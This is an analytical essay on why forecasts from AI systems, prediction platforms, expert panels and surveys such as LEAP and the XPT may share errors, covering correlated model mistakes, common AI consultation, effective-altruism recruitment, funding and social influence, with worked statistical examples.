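### AI systems as repeated members

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, was also using it to bet on Kalshi with a portfolio that started at $100,000. Unlike a human expert, a system like this can answer thousands of questions on every platform that admits it, so it could take part in many more sources than any person.

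Preseen, another company whose system appears in more than one place, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader with that much money could hold a large share of the weight in a small market, like the ten traders in the example above.

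Metaculus (2026) announced that it would run major AI models on its questions with a standard prompt, and that developers' bots would compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. The community prediction, which journalists quote, excludes bots by default, so they have little direct effect on it. But a person who reads a bot's answer and then enters a similar number counts as a human forecaster, and Metaculus can't easily filter out such forecasts.

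AI forecasting systems with different names, even those from rival companies, may also be built on the same model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude plus a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through research and gives it tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary general models only about six months behind the specialised systems, which suggests that much of a specialised system's forecasting ability comes from the underlying model.

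Competition gives the companies a reason to differ. Mantic, a British company, feeds its system paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' past accuracy to decide which of them to use. But according to Hindustan Times, some of the best systems combine models from several firms. This may make each system more accurate but also more like its competitors, since they can all combine the same few models.

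### How similar the models' mistakes are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78.

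Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise is stronger than the measurement supports. Spiro doesn't separate the events that happened from those that didn't, and on that measure even the conditionally independent forecasters who always said 80 or 20 percent had a correlation of 0.64. The models' 0.77 therefore probably overstates how far they share mistakes. Spiro also cites earlier work in which the usual correlation between human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if that work used the same measure on similar questions.

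Spiro also found that all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging the models would leave most of that bias in place, regardless of the correlation.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem with outcomes, because researchers can check whether two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of such questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or of similar size made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the same is true of forecasting, relying on only the best systems will reduce the variety among the systems used.

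*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how similar errors weaken a majority vote. Models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Legal questions have settled answers, so the exact figures don't apply to forecasts.

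*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models add more variety to a group of forecasts than others. The study used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained by Mantic, the authors' company, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two were nearly interchangeable.

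The study measured how much the models' forecasts differed, so it doesn't provide an error correlation for the effective-number formula. It also reported no margins of error, and Mantic has a commercial interest in showing that its own model adds something. The ranking is still useful evidence that a fourth or fifth AI forecast can add almost nothing if its model is much like the others.

AI forecasts may depend on human crowds too. In *ForecastBench*, Karger and colleagues took questions from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a RAND platform, and showed some of the models the crowd's forecast. If a model failed to answer one of these questions, they used the crowd's forecast as its answer. Until a question resolved, they scored each answer by how close it was to the crowd's forecast from the day before. This is a reasonable way to get early scores, but it rewards developers whose systems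 predict the crowd's forecast on platforms such as Metaculus or Manifold. Agreement between such a system and the platform would be weak evidence that either is right.

### People who consult the same model

AI could connect the sources even if no bot submitted a forecast. Telling the Future says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If people on a platform, a panel and a survey all consult the same model, its mistakes can affect forecasts in all three.

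Even a small amount of reliance on an AI system can make a forecaster more accurate. Suppose people are estimating when a milestone will arrive, and each person puts 80 percent of the weight on their own estimate and 20 percent on the same AI system's answer. If the people and the system each have a typical error of six years, and all of these errors are unrelated, each person's typical error falls from six years to about five.

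With 1,900 independent people, individual errors almost cancel, and the crowd's average has a typical error of 0.14 years. When everyone consults the system, a fifth of the system's error remains in the average however many people take part, and the typical error rises to 1.2 years. If a panel of 60 different people uses the system in the same way, the panel's error has a correlation of 0.88 with the crowd's, or 0.64 if everyone gives the system a weight of only 10 percent. Twenty shared members produced a correlation of only 0.06 between crowds of these sizes.

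The example exaggerates the harm, because human errors are never fully independent and a system much more accurate than the people consulting it could improve the crowd's accuracy. Using several systems helps a little. If people split evenly among three systems whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the crowd's typical error would fall from 1.2 years to about 1.0.

Spiro looked for this kind of influence in Metaculus' history, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community prediction before November with the first one after the start of February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the forecasts the language models later produced. The community predictions had moved slightly in that direction, but they had also moved towards the true outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro found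 no clear sign of separate influence from the models.

The estimated pull was 2.3 percent of the distance between the earlier community prediction and the models' forecast (95 percent confidence interval: −2.7 to 7.3 percent). The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting a true pull of that size. The later reading was also taken about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have been using it routinely. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, who can consult systems that now win forecasting tournaments.

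## Recruitment from the same community

Critics suspect that members of the effective altruism (EA) movement make up much of both the AI forecasting platforms and the panels, and that EA members expect faster or more dangerous AI than other informed people do. If so, two sources could make the same errors even if they share no participants.

### Two crowds with no member in common

The shared-member formula treats different people's errors as unrelated, so it gives a correlation of zero for crowds with no members in common. Suppose instead that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, whether or not they are in the same crowd, and that each person's typical error in dating a milestone is six years. We can then split each error into a part that everyone shares, typically 1.9 years (√0.1 × 6), and a private part, typically 5.7 years (√0.9 × 6).

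In a single forecast, the private error is much larger than the shared error, but averaging shrinks only the private error. It falls to 0.73 years in the average of a 60-person panel and to 0.13 years in the average of a 1,900-person platform, while the shared error stays at 1.9 years in both. Most of the error in each average is therefore shared, and the two averages have a correlation of 0.93.

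People in different crowds may have less in common than people in the same crowd. Let ρ be the correlation between two people in one crowd and κ the correlation between two people in different crowds. Every pair with one person from each crowd contributes κσ², so the covariance of the averages is also κσ². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

Correlation = κ / √{[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n₁] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n₂]}

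The table applies this to crowds of 60 and 1,900, with ρ at 0.1.

| Correlation between people in different crowds (κ) | Correlation between the two averages | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

For very large crowds, the result approaches κ/ρ, so this ratio matters more than the size of either value. If both were only 0.01, too small to notice by comparing individuals, the two averages would still have a correlation of about 0.60.

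The averages can still be good when the correlation is high. In the first example, the panel's typical error is 2.0 years, compared with six for one person. But most of the remaining error is shared, so the second crowd can't remove it.

How much of any shared error comes from EA depends on how many people with EA ties each source has and how differently they forecast from other forecasters.

### Ties to effective altruism in the XPT and LEAP

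When FRI asked the XPT's participants about their backgrounds, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters said they had attended an EA meetup. If everyone answered, that is roughly 34 of the 80 experts and 8 of the 89 superforecasters.

The gap is to be expected given how FRI recruited the experts. It contacted organisations working on existential risk as well as university departments and research labs, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose from hundreds of people who had expressed interest. At least one participant found the tournament through Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many EA readers. Most superforecasters, by contrast, qualified through geopolitical tournaments, where an interest in existential risk gave no advantage.

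FRI started from lists of people to invite to LEAP, so it could compare respondents with the group it had targeted. Murphy and colleagues found that 28 percent of the experts who answered the first wave had EA ties, compared with 14 percent of the target group. The two groups were much closer in experience and prominence. Half of the respondents had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56 percent of invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those on the list.

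Taken at face value, these figures mean that people with EA ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them: (28/14) / (72/86). The true ratio may be lower, because the respondents also include people whom FRI invited later and left out of the target. Some worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and others were among 172 extra people invited through recommendations. FRI asked each recommender to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, presumably to keep the panel from filling up with like-minded friends.

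FRI defined EA ties broadly so that its result would be an upper bound. The definition covers people who publicly endorse EA or describe themselves as affiliated with or adjacent to it, and people whose work focuses on AI safety or on global catastrophic or existential risks. It also covers anyone who has ever had funding ties to EA, or whose employer has, so a researcher who dislikes the movement would count if they work at a think tank that once took an EA grant.

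In the XPT figures, the same researcher would count only after going to a meetup, and a student who went once out of curiosity would count too. So the drop from 42 to 28 percent doesn't show that FRI's second panel had weaker ties than its first.

### How FRI reduced the weight of EA respondents

Suppose 100 experts answer, 28 of them have EA ties, and the target share is 14 percent. Each expert with EA ties gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and each of the others gets 86/72, or about 1.19. If EA ties were the only trait that mattered, no further adjustment would be needed.

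But FRI also wants employees of top AI labs to count for 18 percent. Suppose 8 of the 100 work at such labs and half of them have EA ties. After the first step, the lab employees count for 6.8 percent, so raking multiplies their weights by about 2.7 and slightly lowers everyone else's. This raises the EA share to 15.9 percent, because EA ties are more common among the lab employees than among the others. Raking then returns the EA share to 14 percent, which lowers the lab share to 17.7 percent. The two adjustments repeat until both shares are close to their targets.

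FRI weighted its experts on eight traits, which brought the EA share in the first wave to 12 percent, slightly below the target. Murphy and colleagues express the resulting change in each expert median as a fraction of the standard deviation of the experts' forecasts. The typical change was zero in all three waves, and the largest changes were −0.38 and +0.28. In the second wave, at least half of the medians did not measurably move. People's preference for round numbers may explain some of this stability. If many experts answer 20 percent, the median can stay at 20 even when the weights change a good deal.

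### What the unchanged results leave open

The comparison is not a very sensitive test of whether people with EA ties forecast differently. Even if they answered half a standard deviation higher than everyone else, a substantial difference, cutting their share from 28 to 12 percent would lower the overall average by only 0.08 standard deviations (0.16 × 0.5).

Changes of about that size did occur in the first wave, when a quarter of the expert medians fell by at least 0.07 standard deviations, and in the third, when a quarter fell by at least 0.09. Weighting on any of the eight traits could have caused them, because the published comparison applies all the weights at once. FRI's weights more than halved the share of people with EA ties and doubled the share of lab employees. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts do, these two adjustments would partly cancel out.

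The null result is good evidence that respondents with EA ties did not shift LEAP's medians much on these questions. But it is compatible with a moderate difference of opinion, and it covers only the questions that FRI asked, which in the first three waves were on topics such as mathematics benchmarks, electricity use and self-driving taxis. Reweighting by EA ties might matter much more for questions about catastrophe, EA's most distinctive concern, such as the XPT's question about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert in the XPT gave that a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent.

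Weights also make the respondents resemble only the people on FRI's list, so if the list leans towards one community, the weighted panel will too. Weights cannot correct for differences within a category either. Someone with no EA ties who agrees to a year of AI surveys may well think AI is more important than a colleague who also has none but ignored the invitation.

People with no formal tie can also have read the same things. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, the most common reason for a high forecast was a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was "close to solving" such a problem. Experts with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the remark, or dismissed corporate statements of that kind. Two people with no EA ties, on different panels, could both rely on the remark and would make the same error if it was exaggerated. FRI can weight responses by age or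 employer, but it has no target for the share of experts who believe the remark.

Even when a community shares an error, reweighting reduces the error more than it reduces the dependence between crowds. In a hypothetical example, two separate crowds of 1,000 people each include 28 percent with EA ties. Everyone has a private error of six years, those with ties also share an error of three years, and there are no other shared errors. The shared error contributes 0.84 years to each crowd's average (0.28 × 3), while the private errors contribute only 0.19. The two averages have a correlation of 0.95, although nearly three-quarters of each crowd have no EA ties. Reweighting both crowds to 12 percent cuts the shared contribution to 0.36 years, which improves accuracy, but the correlation is still a little under 0.8.

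### What surveys of platform users can tell us

Metaculus and Manifold may well draw heavily on EA and technology circles, as is often said, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it is for FRI's panels.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, says that Metaculus' forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem to come from people who are unusually interested in AI. This is an impression, and many people are interested in AI without having any connection to EA. Such interest also does not commit anyone to an early date. Metaculus' median for AGI was 50 years away in 2020 and had come down to 2033 by February 2026. Self-selected enthusiasts presumably produced both figures, though they may not have been the same people.

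A published figure for the share of Metaculus forecasters with EA ties is hard to find. A Metaculus staff member who posts as christian has announced the site's first user survey in nearly three years. With surveys that far apart, any breakdown of users soon goes out of date, and a voluntary survey will over-represent committed users.

*Survey Results Pt. 4* reports about 150 Manifold users' answers to philosophical questions, several of which a survey of professional philosophers had also asked. One was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has already predicted your choice. Among the Manifold respondents, 129 would take one box, 13 would take two, and 11 were undecided, whereas philosophers lean slightly towards two. Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences, was the only ethical theory that most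 respondents accepted.

The survey's author attributes several of the answers to the rationalist movement, a community centred on the website LessWrong that overlaps with EA. The inference is plausible, because one-boxing is the usual answer on LessWrong, but it is indirect. People can choose one box without having heard of LessWrong, and consequentialism is much older than EA.

These users volunteered, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. An earlier survey of the same site found a less lopsided ratio of men to women, which suggests that such results depend heavily on who answers.

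The users' comments on AI also varied far more than their answers to Newcomb's problem, so any outlook they share had not led them to the same forecast. One put the chance that everyone dies at 90 percent, and another expected no rogue superhuman intelligence in the next hundred years.

*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by someone who had used the site for about 400 days in a row, denies that the site expresses a collective EA or rationalist view. This is one user's opinion, and without a count of users, the opposite claim is also an opinion. The evidence for a link to technology companies is slightly stronger because it comes from Manifold's letter to investors, but the letter gave no percentage. The share of either platform's users with EA ties is currently unknown, and so is how much dependence those ties create.

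### Researchers who don't answer

AI Impacts finds researchers to survey through their publications, so it doesn't rely on any movement's channels. However, only about 17 percent of the researchers it invited answered its 2022 survey. If half of the respondents expected a milestone by some date, the share of all invitees who expected it could in principle be anywhere from 8.5 to 91.5 percent, because the other 83 percent didn't answer.

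The real uncertainty is surely smaller, but ordinary behaviour could produce a noticeable bias. If a fifth of the invited researchers were especially worried about AI and twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up a third of the respondents.

LEAP's figures suggest that people with EA ties could realistically be twice as likely as others to take part. Employees of top labs, however, were only about 40 percent as likely as other experts to take part. These two effects could push forecasts in opposite directions. LEAP asks for a much longer commitment than AI Impacts does, so neither ratio necessarily applies to AI Impacts. A low response rate makes bias possible, but it does not show whether the forecasts are biased or in which direction.

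Question wording may be a bigger problem for these surveys than nonresponse. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents to the 2023 edition gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20 percent chance that all occupations could be automated by 2079. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the change in wording seems to have moved the answer by decades. Comparing this survey with LEAP or Metaculus therefore requires checking the questions before attributing a difference to the people who answered.

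### Common funders

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker with close links to EA, has funded both LEAP and Metaculus. Craig Falls has also supported LEAP. This funding is documented, but any effect it had on the forecasts is only suspected.

FRI pays its experts for taking part and for accuracy, so they have no direct reason to give answers that would please the funder. An indirect influence is easier to imagine, since people at institutions that depend on the same funder may have absorbed some of its outlook. FRI's reweighting partly checks for this, because it counts people whose employers have taken EA money as having EA ties. Giving less weight to everyone with EA ties made little difference.

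A funder could also affect which sources exist and which questions they include, and changing the weights can't test for that. The sources share some questions. Murphy and colleagues say LEAP takes some of its questions from prediction platforms, and 33 superforecasters in the XPT were asked to predict when AGI would arrive, using Metaculus' definition. 80,000 Hours criticises that definition as both too strict, because it requires general robotic abilities, and too lax, because it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights.

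If the criticism is right, both groups worked on a poor proxy for what readers care about, and agreement between them would not reveal the problem. The link between the two sources is documented, but nothing suggests that a funder asked for it. Researchers often reuse questions simply to make their results comparable.

### Knowledge or bias

People with EA ties might forecast differently because they know more about AI. If so, panels with many such people are well informed, and giving their forecasts less weight would discard expertise. This is a serious objection, since many people in EA have spent years on the subject.

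The XPT can't settle whether its experts and superforecasters differ on extinction because of their work or their social ties to EA. About 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, and 42 percent had been to EA meetups. Among the superforecasters, the figures were 11 and 9 percent. LEAP's definition of EA ties combines work and social ties, because working on AI safety is enough to qualify.

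A better test would compare people who know about the same amount but differ in their ties to the community. Samotsvety's estimates of AI takeover come fairly close to this, since the team shared much of its reading and discussion. The full team's estimate was 25 percent, while that of the five members who had been less involved in EA was 14 percent. This suggests that ties make some difference beyond shared reading, though five people is a very small sample.

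If knowledge of AI strongly affected forecasts, LEAP's computer scientists should differ from its economists. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. With roughly 70 to 120 people in each group, they could have missed moderate differences. Still, on capabilities and adoption, professional knowledge of AI seems to shift the typical forecast about as little as EA ties do. Cutting the weight of people with EA ties should have moved the medians if they were badly biased or if special knowledge led them to very different forecasts, so the null result from reweighting counts against both views.

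The question of extinction remains open, and no short-run record can settle it directly, though both XPT groups underestimated AI progress up to 2025.

Suppose the objection is right, and the community's knowledge cuts the shared error in the first example from 1.9 years to 1.0. The panel's typical error then falls from 2.0 years to about 1.2, and the platform's from 1.9 to about 1.0. Each source is now much more accurate and deserves more trust. But their errors still have a correlation of 0.80, so a reader who has seen one learns little more from the other.

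## Forecasts that participants see before they answer

Two sources with different members and different backgrounds can still produce similar forecasts if the members of one have seen the other's forecasts. Answers within a source can also become similar when people see what earlier participants said. Some of this exposure is unavoidable for anyone who takes part. Participants have reported some of the rest, and the remainder is likely but unconfirmed.

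| Channel | What the forecaster sees | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The community prediction, once the hidden period ends | Built in, but users can switch it off |
| Prediction markets | The current price | Built in |
| XPT | Teammates' forecasts and arguments | Built in |
| LEAP background notes | Benchmark scores, official statistics, company figures | Built in |
| Statements by laboratory leaders | Claims about what AI will soon do | Documented for some panelists |
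| LEAP's published results | Earlier medians and the reasons for them | Likely |
| Press coverage and dashboards | Platform forecasts and earlier surveys | Likely |

### The number on the screen

Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts might bias later ones. After that, users see it beside their own forecast unless they turn it off in their settings. Some questions about AGI have been open for years, so almost anyone who comes to them now can see the community prediction before making a forecast.

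Forecasters who return to a Metaculus question also see the community prediction. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10 percent of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it, and sends a reminder beforehand. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can change substantially once roughly the square root of the number of forecasters enter or update a forecast, which is about 44 people on a question with 1,900. The forecasts with the most weight are therefore mostly ones that people made when they could see the community prediction.

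A forecaster can earn a good score by copying that answer. Suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar gave 80, 60 and 20 percent, and a fourth forecaster, Dana, copies their median, 60. Her Peer score is about +27 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The scoring rule doesn't discourage this, because it rewards people for reporting what they believe, and someone who trusts the crowd believes the crowd's number.

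Metaculus acknowledges that people could get decent scores by always copying the community prediction. It therefore hides that prediction for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions. On some of them, that period counts for half or even all of a user's coverage, a measure of how much of the question's lifetime the user had a forecast in place.

Market operators can't hide the price, since traders need it to decide whether to buy. But someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, so her agreement doesn't change it. On Metaculus, the same person would enter a forecast and increase the number of people who appear to agree.

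Traders can copy a platform's forecast into a market. A trader who sees 60 percent on Metaculus and a price of 0.50 on Manifold can buy until the price reaches 0.60, without knowing anything about the subject. The two forecasts would then match because of one person's trades, and the trading record wouldn't show why she made them.

### What panels and surveys show their participants

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT so that participants would exchange views. They first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

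LEAP panelists see background information, historical figures and the rules for settling each question before they enter their forecasts, according to Murphy and colleagues. The questions in the first wave and the first three questions in the second include no forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold or any other prediction platform. The nearest thing is a link to official US employment projections for 2033.

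The notes do give panelists a common starting point. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, panelists learned that the best AI system had solved 19 percent and got a link to a dashboard run by Epoch AI. For a question about self-driving taxis, FRI divided Waymo's roughly 36,000 rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million rides across all companies, and estimated that self-driving taxis provided 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips.

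Notes like these keep people from wasting time on basic facts, but any mistake in them reaches every respondent. Respondents to a question about generative AI at work saw a baseline of 2 percent of US work hours. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030, nine times the baseline shown. If the experts had arrived at their forecasts by multiplying the baseline, the revised figure would have led them to about 37 percent. They may not have reasoned that way, but anyone who did, in any of LEAP's groups, made the same error. In another question, FRI's table overstated total blue-collar jobs by about 350,000, although the growth rate printed below it was correct.

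LEAP also loses some private information because several panelists skip questions on which they have inside knowledge. There are good ethical and legal reasons for this, but the remaining forecasts rely more on public information.

AI Impacts gives its respondents less information. Its main timeline question is about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate either how many years it will take for the chance of such machines to reach certain levels or what the chance is by certain dates. The question includes no forecast from a platform or an earlier survey. Elsewhere, the survey shows some respondents a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI could be dangerous, but the passage gives no probability.

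Respondents to either survey may know the platforms' numbers anyway. Journalists quote the community prediction, and anyone interested enough in AI to answer a long survey has probably seen such a figure. LEAP's own results are also public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 in the first wave, published the answers, and repeated the question in the eighth wave, so panelists could have looked up the earlier result. Doing so would not have helped them win accuracy prizes, because the institute had told panelists in the first wave that it would not settle this question, as the answer is inherently subjective.

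### Copying a number and reading the same evidence

Forecasts become more alike when people copy the same forecast or rely on the same evidence, but copying loses more information. A combined forecast already summarises other people's evidence and judgement. Someone who copies it adds nothing to it, and someone who moves halfway towards it may count evidence twice, since the crowd has probably read the same benchmark results.

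People who share only evidence, and not a forecast, still have to interpret it themselves. Every LEAP panelist who answered the FrontierMath question had seen the 19 percent baseline. The median expert expected a score of 75 percent by 2030, but a quarter expected 60 percent or less, and 23 percent expected at least 90 percent. If they had all copied a platform's forecast, that disagreement would have disappeared, along with any information it gave about how strongly the evidence points one way.

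Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that the biggest influence on his Millennium Prize forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and said he was in effect forecasting whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". He also considered the general pace of AI progress and how long the problems had gone unsolved.

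Panelists who relied on Hassabis's statement were using public evidence, though that evidence was itself a forecast. He presumably knew things about DeepMind's work that outsiders didn't, which is a reason to listen to him, but he also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Each of these panelists judged separately whether to believe him, unlike people who copy a number.

Forecasters may not all know the same public evidence, either. Mayland read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, and found that it waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. He therefore put the chance of success by the end of 2027 at 2 percent. The rule was public, but it wasn't in LEAP's notes, so a panelist who relied only on the notes would have missed it.

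### Questions that the panel itself will settle

The answers to some LEAP questions depend on the panel itself. In the first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best description at the end of 2030. Because respondents had to predict the panel's judgment, FRI told them how many panelists came from each field. It plans to resolve the question by surveying the panel again.

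Such questions make panelists' answers depend on one another, because answering well requires guessing what the other panelists will think. Suppose I expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it if progress isn't. If I give rapid progress a 23 percent chance, I should expect 36 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" on average (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). My answer is then 13 points higher than the probability I give rapid progress, only because of how I expect the panel to vote.

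The same rule makes people appear to agree more than they do. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance should answer 27, and someone who gives it 40 percent should answer 48, so their answers differ by 21 points although their beliefs differ by 30. If both expected the panel's votes to be less clear-cut, at 70 percent with rapid progress and 30 percent without it, their answers would be 34 and 46, only 12 points apart. Any mistaken belief that panelists share about one another also moves all their answers in the same direction.

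FRI's first report on LEAP, in November 2025, nevertheless presented the result as a belief about AI. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, and the report stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match it. A blogger who writes as titotal, following up a problem that Yarrow Bouchard had noticed, showed that FRI had mixed up three questions:

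- how likely rapid progress is, which is what the main text reported
- how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", which is what a footnote described
- what share of the panel will choose "rapid", which is what FRI had asked

The last two differ in the same way as a candidate's chance of winning and her share of the vote. A forecast that she will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning.

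FRI corrected the wording of its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. The description is now accurate, but nobody knows which question the respondents had in mind. The question text ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. If FRI's own staff confused the three versions, other panelists probably did too. The 23 percent is therefore partly a forecast of votes and probably partly a forecast of AI progress, in unknown proportions.

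FRI defended the format by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that nobody can score the forecasts without an agreed outcome. Ezra Karger of FRI added that it is useful to ask a stubborn panelist what his peers will conclude, because this separates his opinion from theirs. titotal replied that one answer can't separate them. A forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

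I find titotal's reply convincing for anyone who wants to know what the experts believe. Titotal suggests asking for the belief directly and adding a question that can be scored, which would serve both purposes. Karger also complained that critics gave one question too much attention, and titotal accepted that the error didn't overturn the report's main findings. The error concerned one of 18 questions, though it was one of the few about AI progress in general.

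Bouchard also objected that the scenarios themselves might influence the answers. Even the slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. At the time, Metaculus' median date for a reliable general household robot was in mid-2032, after the period that LEAP asked about. Panelists who thought the slow scenario was too fast had no slower one to choose. All the panelists read the same descriptions, so any influence would have acted on everyone.

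FRI also uses answers from one wave to write questions for the next. In the first wave, panelists listed what they saw as the main cognitive limitations of AI. FRI turned their answers into a list that included hallucination, shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked what percentage of expert panelists would call each one serious in 2030. It did the same with barriers to adoption in the second and third waves. This is a sensible way to find out what matters to experts, but the panel's earlier views determine which answers are available.

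### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see one another's answers. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its borders and the number of murders in a year. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw either the group's average, everybody's individual answers, or no information about the others' answers.

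When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become reliably more accurate. The range of answers sometimes narrowed so much that the true value was near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident, but neither they nor an outside observer could safely take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) obtained a more favourable result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate things such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants gave one answer alone and then revised it twice. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of four others. In other groups, one central person was connected to everyone else. Control groups saw no one else's answers.

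The groups in which everyone had equal influence became more accurate, even though their answers became more alike. They improved because people whose first answers were poor tended to revise more. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people say 9, 11 and 22, which averages 14. If the first two move a tenth of the way to the average and the third moves halfway, they end up at 9.5, 11.3 and 18, and the average falls to 12.9. In the groups with one central person, accuracy depended on whether that person's answer pulled the others towards the truth or away from it.

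Metaculus' display is more like the first arrangement, since no individual dominates the median. A remark by a famous laboratory leader is more like the second. A remark by Hassabis, for example, would improve everyone's forecasts if he were well informed and worsen them if he were exaggerating.

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied Estimize, a website whose users forecast companies' earnings. This is closer to AI forecasting than questions about jars of sweets or Swiss borders, where the answers already exist and few participants have private information. The paper tracked what users viewed and found that those who viewed more public information, including earlier forecasts, put less weight on what they knew themselves. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average forecast was less accurate.

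People who look at more information might differ in other ways, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen stocks and users, the site hid the other forecasts until the user had answered. These blind forecasts were individually less accurate than those other users made at about the same time with the information visible, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate. This persuaded Estimize to make everyone forecast blind first from November 2015.

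### Better forecasters, worse crowd

Both results can hold at once, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 100 people estimate when a milestone will arrive. Each person's error is typically six years and unrelated to anyone else's. The first ten answer without seeing any other estimates, and the other 90 see the average of those ten. For simplicity, the displayed average doesn't change as more people answer.

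| Weight that the later 90 give the displayed figure | Typical error of each of the 90 | Typical error of the average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 years | 0.6 years |
| One-half | 3.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Ten-elevenths | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |

The average of the first ten forecasts has a typical error of 1.9 years, so later forecasters benefit from using it, but their answers then share its error. If each gives it a weight of one-half, their individual answers become almost twice as accurate, while the crowd's error nearly doubles. The average of all 100 answers is then only about as accurate as the average of 31 independent ones, even though the later answers are half as spread out as they would have been.

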